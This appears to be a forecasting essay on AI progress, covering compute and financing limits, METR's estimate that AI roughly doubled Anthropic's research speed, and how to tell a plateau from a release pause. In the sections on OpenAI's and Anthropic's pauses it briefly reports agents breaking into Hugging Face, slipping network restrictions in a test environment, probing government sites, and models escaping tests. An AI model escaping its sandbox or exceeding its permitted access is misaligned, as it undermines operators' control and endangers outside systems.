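Capability still rose. Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 on Anthropic's index, up from 169.9 for Fable 5 about two months earlier, with virtually no change in loss. In September, Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on both measures, with a loss of 0.243 and a score of 177.4, although the Opus models are smaller than the Fable ones. If size had been the main reason for the jump, a smaller model shouldn't have overtaken the Fable models within five months.

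Anthropic's score on the index also kept rising quickly after the Mythos jump. It rose at about 16 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then averaged 22 points a year until Fable 5, a period that includes the jump. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, it rose at about 23 points a year. If the jump had been a one-off, the rate should have dropped back towards 16.

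dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, came to a similar view from the data that METR published in its review of Anthropic. A jump alone doesn't fit, but a substantial jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the data quite well. That would make the later slope about 25 points a year, close to the 23 of the released models. dprkay attributes the steeper slope to Anthropic's use of Mythos for its own research, but a late boost from RL would look the same on the graph.

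Model size most likely explains some of the jump at Mythos and none of what followed. Forecasters will overestimate the trend if they draw a line from before Mythos to just after it, and underestimate it if they dismiss everything since April as a one-off.

### Chips, money and power

All of the above depends on chips. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This is the clearest slowdown in any of the inputs. On a power law, progress depends on the number of tenfold increases in computing power, and each one now takes two and a half years, compared with one year and three months at the 2023 rate. Additional chips therefore contribute roughly half as much to progress each year as they did in 2023.

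Capabilities improved faster over the same period, so better methods, better data and RL must have more than made up the difference. Progress now depends more on them than it did in 2023. If gains from them slow, growth in chips alone will not sustain the present rate.

The supply of inference compute has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates how many AI agents all the chips sold so far could run. The 4.6-fold increase in the year to mid-2026 came largely from newer chips, and Epoch expects growth to slow. Even this increase may not be enough to run agents at the limit of their ability. If the time horizon grows eightfold a year and the computation per task grows in proportion, 4.6 times the capacity can run only about 58% as many of the longest tasks as the year before. Models would have to use fewer tokens per task to close the gap. Such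 a shortage immediately leads to higher prices, usage limits or shorter reasoning, and it can make public models look worse even if research is progressing as before.

A shortage of new chips takes much longer to affect frontier models. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra NVL576 system for 2027, but in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects data centres to install only a fraction of these systems by the end of 2028 and most of them in 2029. Developers then have to train models on them, so if companies cancelled their orders for such a system today, frontier models might not show the effect until 2029.

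Money could become a limit before technology does. If the price of computation fell by 30% a year and a company bought 2.5 times as much each year as the year before, its spending would grow by 75% a year. Annual spending of $100 billion would reach about $1.6 trillion after five years. Few companies could pay that without AI revenues on a similar scale.

For now, borrowing covers part of the gap. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. It also said that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. The Stanford panel said AI "is not yet paying its way", having seen no sign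 of those profits so far in either macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

That is a serious weakness, but lenders care about expected revenue, which depends on whether the models keep improving. If progress visibly stalled, investors could lend less and companies could order fewer chips, which would slow progress further a few years later. A financial shock unrelated to AI could also cut the supply of chips, even while the research was going well.

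Power is the limit whose timing is hardest to predict. The Stanford panel says that data centres are straining supplies of energy and fresh water, and Constantin reports that American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Each vote stops or delays building in one place, but companies can look for another site, so the votes at first cause delays and raise costs. They don't affect data centres already running, and most of those under construction have their power arranged, so local opposition in 2026 would hold back the models of 2028 or later.

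A credit crisis could slow frontier progress within months, even with every data centre still running at full capacity. That is sooner than the time it takes to build data centres would suggest. A company that could no longer borrow would need revenue immediately, and the easiest way to get it would be to move chips from experiments and training to serving paying customers.

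## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Unlike the supply of chips, research labour can grow as soon as a model improves, because companies use each new model to help develop the next. If this help grows quickly enough, it could cancel out a slowdown caused by a shortage of another input. It could also be substantial but too weak to do that, so the outcome depends on how much each model speeds up work on the next.

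### The three stages of the loop

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, describes this process as a loop with three stages. More capable models provide more quality-adjusted research labour. More labour raises total research effort, which also includes the computation used for experiments. More effort then produces more capable models. Davidson's key question in *Updates from METR report* (2026) is whether the loop could speed up over time even if an AI company got no more chips.

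The strength of each stage is an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three:

r = a × b × c.

Here a is how much labour rises when capability rises by 1%, b is how much effort rises when labour rises by 1%, and c is how much capability rises when accumulated research rises by 1%. Percentage changes in an ECI score aren't meaningful, so capability is measured as effective compute, the amount of computation an older method would need to produce an equally good model.

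As an invented example, suppose c is 1 and b is 0.5. Doubling capability then requires doubling all the research done so far, so each doubling takes twice as much new research as the one before. In a strong loop, where a is 3, a doubling of capability multiplies labour by 8 and effort by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The company has twice as much research to do but does it 2.8 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 71% as long. In a weak loop, where a is 1, labour doubles and effort rises by a factor of 1.4, so the next doubling takes 41% longer.

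| Months for each doubling of capability | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong loop, r = 1.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Weak loop, r = 0.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 |

If r were exactly 1, every doubling would take six months. The strong loop, taken literally, would fit infinitely many doublings into less than 21 months. Other limits would stop it first, since a company's biggest training runs alone take three or four months.

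A weak loop still helps a company that keeps adding chips and staff. In the long run, a weak loop of strength r multiplies the rate of progress from that growth alone by 1/(1 − r), so a strength of 0.5 doubles it. If growth in chips and staff halved while the loop strengthened from 0 to 0.5, the company would eventually return to its old pace. If that growth then halved again with the loop still at 0.5, progress would halve too. Keeping up the pace with no new chips would require a loop with a strength of at least 1.

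### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent 12 August to 29 October at the company and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The assessment also drew on internal data about pretraining, RL, training compute, headcount, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. However, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

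METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the truth were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends a good deal on the analysis. Other ways of handling the benchmark data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says that last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

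METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true figure is 1.4, AI would have added only about 0.3. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

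That doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was getting a late boost from large-scale RL, because the company could have moved existing computation into RL without increasing the total. METR had figures on RL and could examine this much better than outsiders can. But outsiders can't follow its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

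The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgment. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. It disclosed that one team member had a possible conflict of interest, having declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. And before METR had reached a conclusion on how Anthropic divided its computation between capabilities and safety, Anthropic dropped that planned check.

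Anthropic's own figures are close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

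The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but a doubling matters under Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets the policy's threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress" if capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic said that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

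### How much faster the researchers work

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works backwards from the doubling in three steps.

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better methods, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose training computation used to provide 40% of the growth and methods 60%. If training computation keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total growth rate requires methods to provide 160% of the original total, or 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra puts this multiple at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

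Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, effort rises only with the square root of labour, as in the invented loop above, so labour must have increased four- to ninefold. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary labour speed-up may be about tenfold. She means that everyone would have to do everything ten times as fast, which would help much more than having ten times as many people.

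Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. This matches the calculated figure, but the calculation is very sensitive to the assumed pace of progress. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, methods need to provide 100% of the earlier pace instead of 60%, and the first two steps give a labour speed-up of less than threefold, even if AI caused all of the acceleration.

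People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025, although the developers thought the tools had made them faster. The models have improved a lot since then, but the experiment has become difficult to repeat. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers declined to join a second study because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers benefited most from AI, the study would underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure the time people spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

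METR avoided the first problem in a later pilot by giving everyone an AI model and randomly assigning either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which was released about four months later. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that further trains an existing model) run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of people with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

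The pilot suggests that four months of progress can make a large difference at the first stage of the loop, from capability to labour. But it covered one task with an easily measured result, the kind of work models do best. Improvements usually get harder to find as such work goes on, so a modest advantage in the final result can correspond to hours of saved time. People with Fable 5 therefore didn't necessarily end up with a script 1.8 times as fast. The pilot also doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

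OpenAI reported in September that, by mid-August, its researchers' agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Researchers were also asking one another for help less often, and one team stopped holding its sessions for troubleshooting experiments after attendance fell.

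These figures would mean about four times as much labour as before if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, but only about 1.8 times as much if it were worth a quarter of that. The true value is hard to estimate because agents still needed a lot of steering from people, especially on complex tasks. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than these measures do. Its report supports the view that agents are speeding up research, but provides no independent estimate of the size of the effect.

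### What could hold the loop back

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that part instantaneous. They still have to do the other half, so they finish their projects at most twice as fast. In general, if coding takes up a share s of the work time, faster coding can't speed up the whole by more than a factor of 1/(1 − s). This is the simplest bottleneck argument for why a large gain in programming speed may speed up research only slightly. OpenAI similarly argues in its report that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit further progress.

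Anthropic's data are hard to reconcile with the strictest version of this argument, in which every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. If coding had previously taken half their working time, fixed proportions would have allowed them at most to double their useful output of both code and other work. Either much of the additional code is worth little, or code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run.

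Both are probably true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, and half of the remaining increase goes into features nobody would have bothered to write by hand, the eightfold increase shrinks to a twofold gain, which even the strict argument allows. If all the code is as useful as before, and code and other work count equally but can partly replace each other, output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. The same increase in lines of code could therefore mean quite different gains in research.

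The ceiling also rises as AI takes over work other than coding, such as the technical help OpenAI's researchers now get from agents. But high-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what the agents write. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life".

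Computation could be a bottleneck in the same way, because testing ideas requires chips. If labour and computation were needed in fixed proportions, more labour would achieve nothing once the chips were fully used. Davidson thinks METR's finding rules out this strong view, which he has seen economists endorse. Progress roughly doubled even though growth had accelerated only in labour, not in computation.

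He still thinks it plausible that computation will become a bottleneck later, which he always considered more likely than an immediate bottleneck. A company can use its first tenfold increase in labour to design experiments better, fix failed runs sooner and stop unpromising ones early. Once it has eliminated most of the waste, another tenfold increase may add much less, which would lower b in the formula. If b fell from 0.5 to 0.3 in the strong loop, r would drop from 1.5 to 0.9, and progress would gradually slow instead of accelerating.

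Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this limit on experiments and a second obstacle, the months it takes to train each new generation of models. Both would slow the loop, but Forethought finds plausible ways around them. Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs in the past. If a company could halve the computation for an experiment, it could run twice as many on the same chips, and it could use similar savings to shorten its training runs. Davidson also raises the possibility that many useful new methods work only at larger scales of training. In that case, a company without more chips would never discover them, however good its AI researchers were.

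METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is evidence against an early limit, but Anthropic redacted the details of this finding too. A year is also too short to show what would happen after AI had taken over most of the research.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that even fully autonomous AI research wouldn't lead to runaway growth, and estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the scale used above, where a loop sustains itself at 1, its present strength would therefore be about 0.1 to 0.2. A loop of that strength would raise the long-run rate of progress by 11% to 25%.

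One reason he gives is that AI does far worse at real research than on benchmarks, a point he also makes when comparing OpenAI's internal data with time horizons. He also argues that high AI use or code output leads to much smaller gains in research, because returns diminish sharply at each step. Keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and as ideas get harder to find, companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He also saw no runaway acceleration in the data.

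The argument about harder ideas is the strongest of these, and Cotra relies on the same effect when she raises her labour estimate to tenfold. In the invented example, each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the last, so a company that doubled its research effort each time would not speed up. AI can therefore do more and more of the research without progress getting any faster.

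Naam's evidence on present performance is weaker. It depends partly on converting ECI scores into time horizons, which exaggerates the gap between tests and real work. He also wrote in September, about five weeks before METR published its assessment. If METR is right that AI caused most of a 1.9-fold acceleration, progress has been about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. A feedback loop with a strength below 1 would have to be at about 0.4 to sustain that speed-up. This is two to four times Naam's figure but less than half of what self-sustaining progress requires.

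That calculation can't show whether the loop's strength is above or below 1, because it assumes that the rate has settled. A loop with a strength of 1.5 could also produce a 1.6-fold speed-up before reaching a much larger one. If Anthropic's rate stayed at about twice the old one through 2027 while its chips and staff grew as before, that would suggest a strength below 1. If the rate doubled again without faster growth in chips, Naam's estimate would be very hard to defend. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed.

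### Why shorter timelines don't imply runaway growth

Davidson treats METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. For the first conclusion, it is enough that AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster.

The second depends on all three stages of the loop. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he previously thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in research labour. He raised his estimate of the second stage less, because computing power could still become a bottleneck. He raised his estimate of the third only a little. Part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which produced larger capability gains for the same effort, but if AI labour caused most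 of the acceleration, reinforcement learning explains less of it.

People who doubt that AI labour caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of the third stage instead. If progress did become faster, and growth in labour and computation doesn't explain it, the same effort must be producing more capability than before. They could still dispute the acceleration itself, and METR's low estimate of 1.1 leaves some room for that.

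Davidson concludes that the loop may or may not lead to runaway growth. This seems right, since METR measured the combined effect of three stages over one year at one company, and the outcome depends on how each stage behaves at levels of automation that nobody has reached. A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress again even after AI had taken over the research. But even without runaway growth, automation would probably make progress two to three times as fast, and Davidson doubts that the world could cope with that. The team in the earlier example, which had nine months to build a monitor, would then have only three to four and a half months.

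## How to tell a plateau from a pause in releases

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went some weeks without releasing a stronger model and said it had halted part of its training for safety reasons. Outsiders had to decide whether to believe this or suspect that its models had stopped improving. OpenAI held most of the evidence that could have settled the question.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had already announced mathematical results from its next model, Astra. The company wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had helped solve long-standing open problems.

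On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the release needed "a little longer".

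On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider halt. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI cited "rapid progress in our internal research" as one reason for strengthening its safeguards.

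Some online commenters wondered whether AI companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly, as 刘 reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), an article for the Chinese business site Yicai. Siegler mentioned two other possible motives for OpenAI's pause, cutting costs before selling shares to the public and a lack of computing capacity. OpenAI was under financial pressure. According to 刘, its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, while revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion.

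OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating and said the company restarted the large RL run on 28 August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September and planned to open it to paying users over the following days. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed the release by "a certain number of weeks".

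OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest models on 25 September, its second halt. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that five days earlier, an agent in a test environment had got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more alignment work. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again. By 23 October, OpenAI was writing about resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

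These events combined a release pause with pacing, although the halts in training slowed only one company, and only for a matter of weeks.

### Where GPT-6 Astra landed

GPT-6 Astra was roughly on trend. Lee gives it an ECI of 166, four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, and Epoch AI's trend line, extended to 3 September, is at about 165. If OpenAI had been hiding a failure to improve on Sol, we should have seen it in this release.

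Epoch AI's newsletter later gave Astra a score of 169, which would put it almost four points above the line. That comparison is less fair, because Epoch AI revises old scores too. Tech Jack Solutions reported 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in the spring, but the model's score is 161.7 in the September data behind the trend line. If other models' scores have risen similarly since September, the line should be higher.

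The first test results for Astra could easily have misled people into concluding that OpenAI had made no progress since GPT-5.6 Sol. On launch day, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored both models at 61 on its index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, in an assessment that Willison quoted. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra tied with Fable 5.1 at 53, six points above Sol. The index had evidently changed, since Sol's score had dropped by 14 points.

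Test conditions can matter even more. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the testing software preserved its earlier reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A comparison with an earlier model is fair only if both had the same kind of help.

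Astra's score is also weak evidence about the large RL run that OpenAI had put on hold, because that run was for future versions. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to launch its next model soon, but that the halt would affect later releases. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and roughly tied the ECI record, which is better evidence that the pauses didn't hide a plateau. OpenAI has not said how much of that model's improvement came from the delayed run.

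### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. This was closer to a pure release pause, since the model was already trained and Anthropic kept developing others.

In April, Mythos Preview already had the same pretraining loss as Claude Fable 5, which was released to the public in June. Public rankings from April could still have suggested a plateau. Tech Jack Solutions' list of 24 April omitted Mythos Preview and gave ECI scores of 158 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 157 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 155 for Qwen3.5-Omni. Readers might have taken scores this close as a sign that all four companies had reached the same limit.

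The published score for Mythos Preview didn't help much because it is on a different scale from Epoch AI's scores. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed it at 159.2 on Anthropic's own version of the index, which looks like only a one-point lead over GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and too few results connect them to Epoch AI's data for a direct comparison.

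### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the expected signs of a plateau with those of a pause in releases while development continues. Open-weight models are models anyone can download and run.

| Evidence | Plateau | Release pause | What happened from August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal results | Hardly improve, even on tests that are far from saturated | Keep improving | OpenAI reported rapid internal progress |
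| Pretraining loss | Stops falling, or falls too little to improve the finished models | Keeps falling | Anthropic's unreleased models went from 0.238 to 0.225 |
| Training spending | Eventually falls, because more computation no longer pays off | Stays high | New chip capacity was still growing by about 2.5-fold a year in mid-2026 |
| Rival companies | Slow down at about the same level | Keep improving unless they pause too | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and then the record-setting Fable 5.2 |
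| Open-weight models | Catch up with the best closed models, then slow down | Catch up and may overtake the best public ones | GLM 5.3 scored 62% on a test of business workflows, against 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| First release after the gap | Little better than the previous model | Close to the old trend | GPT-6 Astra was about one point above it |

All six rows fit a pause better than a plateau, but some are stronger evidence than others. The strongest evidence would be new results on hard problems whose answers outsiders can check, because a company can't produce those by changing how it reports its scores. OpenAI's general statement about rapid progress is much weaker evidence, because a company whose training run had failed could have written the same thing.

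Companies order chips years in advance, so spending reacts slowly and might continue well into a plateau. It can also fall for unrelated reasons. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs that growth in computing capacity has slowed further since 2024. They add that the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Rival companies are a good comparison only if they haven't slowed down for the same reason. In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But 北京商报 reports that Anthropic also paused non-essential training and froze some of its RL environments after its own models escaped from tests. If one security problem or new law affected every leading company, they could all slow down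 without having reached a technical limit.

Open-weight models give an early warning only once they approach the best public models, since they would catch up during either a plateau or a release pause. If they then overtook those models without slowing, that would rule out a technical limit at that level. GLM 5.3's narrow lead over Sol on one test, on which Astra scored 69%, only hints at this. Open-weight developers may also learn from the outputs of public closed models, in which case a release pause would slow them too.

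If a company halts development itself, as OpenAI partly did, its internal results and pretraining loss could level off as they would in a plateau. Unlike in a plateau, progress should return to about its old rate after training resumes, perhaps after a jump.

New safeguards can also cause a one-time delay. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covers. If that applied to all of a company's computation, the company would need 1.2 times as many chips for the same work. With capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, adding that much would take about two and a half months. The company would stay that far behind its old schedule but progress at the same rate.

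### Why release dates distort the trend

Charts of AI progress usually place each model at its release date, so the slope of the trend line becomes misleading when the delay between the end of training and release varies. If every model came out three months after its training ended, the whole line would shift by three months and its slope would stay the same.

In an invented example, a company trains a new model every six months, and each model scores seven points higher than the last. The company normally releases a model after three months, but it holds back the second one for six.

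| Model | Score | Training ends | Release | Yearly gain by training date | Yearly gain by release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | Month 0 | Month 3 | | |
| Second | 157 | Month 6 | Month 12 | 14 | 9.3 |
| Third | 164 | Month 12 | Month 15 | 14 | 28 |

Progress measured by release date seems to slow by a third and then triple, although the company improved its models at a constant rate. People could easily mistake the apparent acceleration for the effect of AI speeding up its own development.

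A gradual change in the delay is harder to notice. Suppose companies shortened the delay from six months to two months over two years of training. Their models would gain 28 points in those two years but be released over only 20 months, so progress would appear to be 16.8 points a year instead of 14. If longer safety tests later increased the delay, progress would appear to slow.

For Astra, the correction is small. The trend rises 14 points a year, so each week of delay shifts the comparison by a little over a quarter of a point. If OpenAI had held the finished model back for four weeks, it should be compared with the trend line's value four weeks earlier, which is about one point lower. A release pause would have to last several months to seriously distort the chart.

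Plotting models by training date would help distinguish a release pause from pacing. Holding back a finished model would not move its point on the chart, but halting its training would move it to a later date.

However, training has no single end date. A company can finish pretraining in January, most of the RL in April and the final safety training in June, and then update the model again after release. It would have to choose one stage and use its end date consistently. A natural choice is the date it finished training the exact version that testers scored.

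The chart would also need to include unreleased models. If companies published only the models that turned out well, a series of failed runs would look like a long delay. Kaplan's loss curve for Anthropic comes closest because it includes three unreleased models, but outsiders have nothing comparable for most companies.

### How surprising is a gap?

Suppose record-setting models arrive at random, on average every two months, and independently of one another. The probability of seeing none for t months is

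P(no record) = e^(−t/2).

If records arrive at random, two months apart on average, the chance of going six months without one is e^(−3), or about 5%. Thirteen models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, which is slightly more often than one every two months. The gap between Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September was 86 days, and the chance of a gap at least that long is 24%. The summer was less unusual than that figure suggests, because Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1, released in August, a score of 164, which is higher than Fable 5's.

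The 5% figure applies to a six-month period chosen in advance. People usually ask about a plateau after noticing a long gap, and one has many chances to occur. Over twelve successive gaps, which take about two years on average, the chance that at least one lasts six months or more is 46%.

Records also aren't independent, since companies respond to one another. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra reached about the same score within days of each other in November. If records always came in such pairs, with one pair every four months, there would still be an average of one record every two months, but the chance of six months without a record would rise to 22%. If the pauses that OpenAI expects lengthened the average gap between independent records to three months, that chance would be about 14%.

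A six-month gap in releases that has a 5% chance of occurring under normal progress does not imply a 95% chance of a plateau. Suppose someone initially gives normal progress an 85% chance, a release pause 10% and a plateau 5%. If a gap is certain under either a pause or a plateau, seeing one should raise the probability of a pause to 52% and that of a plateau to 26%. The gap is strong evidence that something has changed, but it doesn't help distinguish a pause from a plateau.

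### When new models don't improve

A gap in releases is different from a new model that fails to improve on the old ones. If the trend is 14 points a year, six months without any gain puts the frontier seven points below the trend. But if no company has released a model in those six months, the shortfall reflects only the time since the last release.

If a leading company does release a new model after six months, and it scores no higher than the previous record, the shortfall is much more informative. Suppose that models' scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of about three points. A seven-point shortfall is then about 2.3 standard deviations, and the chance of a result that bad would be about 1% if the trend hadn't changed.

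But the previous record may have been unusually high. If it was three points above the trend, a new model with the same score would be only four points below it, which would happen about 9% of the time. This problem is common because models that set records are more likely than others to have been lucky on the tests.

### How long it takes to detect a slowdown

A slower rate of progress is harder to detect than a complete stop. One method is to fit a straight line to the models released since the suspected change and compare its slope with the old one. The uncertainty in the new slope, known as its standard error, is

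standard error = σ / √(Σ(t − t̄)²).

Here σ is the scatter of the scores, t is each model's date in years, and t̄ is the average date. With a scatter of three points and one model released every two months, three models over four months give a standard error of 12.7 points a year, nearly as large as the trend. Seven models over a year give 3.4 points a year.

A common rule is to accept a difference as real if it is at least twice the standard error. If progress had halved from 14 points a year to seven, the drop of seven points would be just over twice the standard error of 3.4 after a year of data. Chance alone could easily push the measured drop below that threshold, so there would be roughly an even chance of missing the slowdown.

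The next table gives the waiting times for slowdowns of different sizes, assuming that the old slope is known exactly.

| New rate of progress | Time for at least an even chance of detection | Time for at least an 84% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points a year | 8 months | 10 months |
| 7 points a year | 12 months | 16 months |
| 10.5 points a year | 20 months | 28 months |

In practice the old slope is uncertain too, which lengthens the wait, but less scatter would shorten it. Epoch AI's record-setting models up to June 2026 all lay within just over two points of their trend line. With a scatter of 1.5 points, eight months would be enough for at least an even chance of detecting that the slope had halved.

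These times also depend on companies continuing to release models, because a pause in releases produces no new data. The first model after a pause is especially valuable because it comes long after the others and so has a large effect on the slope. It is therefore worth testing more than once and under the same conditions as its predecessors.

### What outsiders can't see

Companies can often detect a plateau much sooner than outsiders can. They can compare each large training run's loss with the loss they predicted, and they have scores from intermediate versions of each model and records of the runs they abandoned. Outsiders usually see only the models a company chooses to release. They often can't tell how much computation a model used, so they can't distinguish a failed attempt at a much larger model from a successful small one.

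OpenAI's pause shows why a plateau can be hard to tell from a pause in releases. On 18 August the company described its largest RL run as "planned" and on hold. On 1 September it wrote that it had restarted a large run "that was previously paused". If this was the same run, outsiders couldn't tell how far it had got before the pause or whether it had been going well. A weak run could have given OpenAI another reason to stop, even if the company's safety concerns were genuine.

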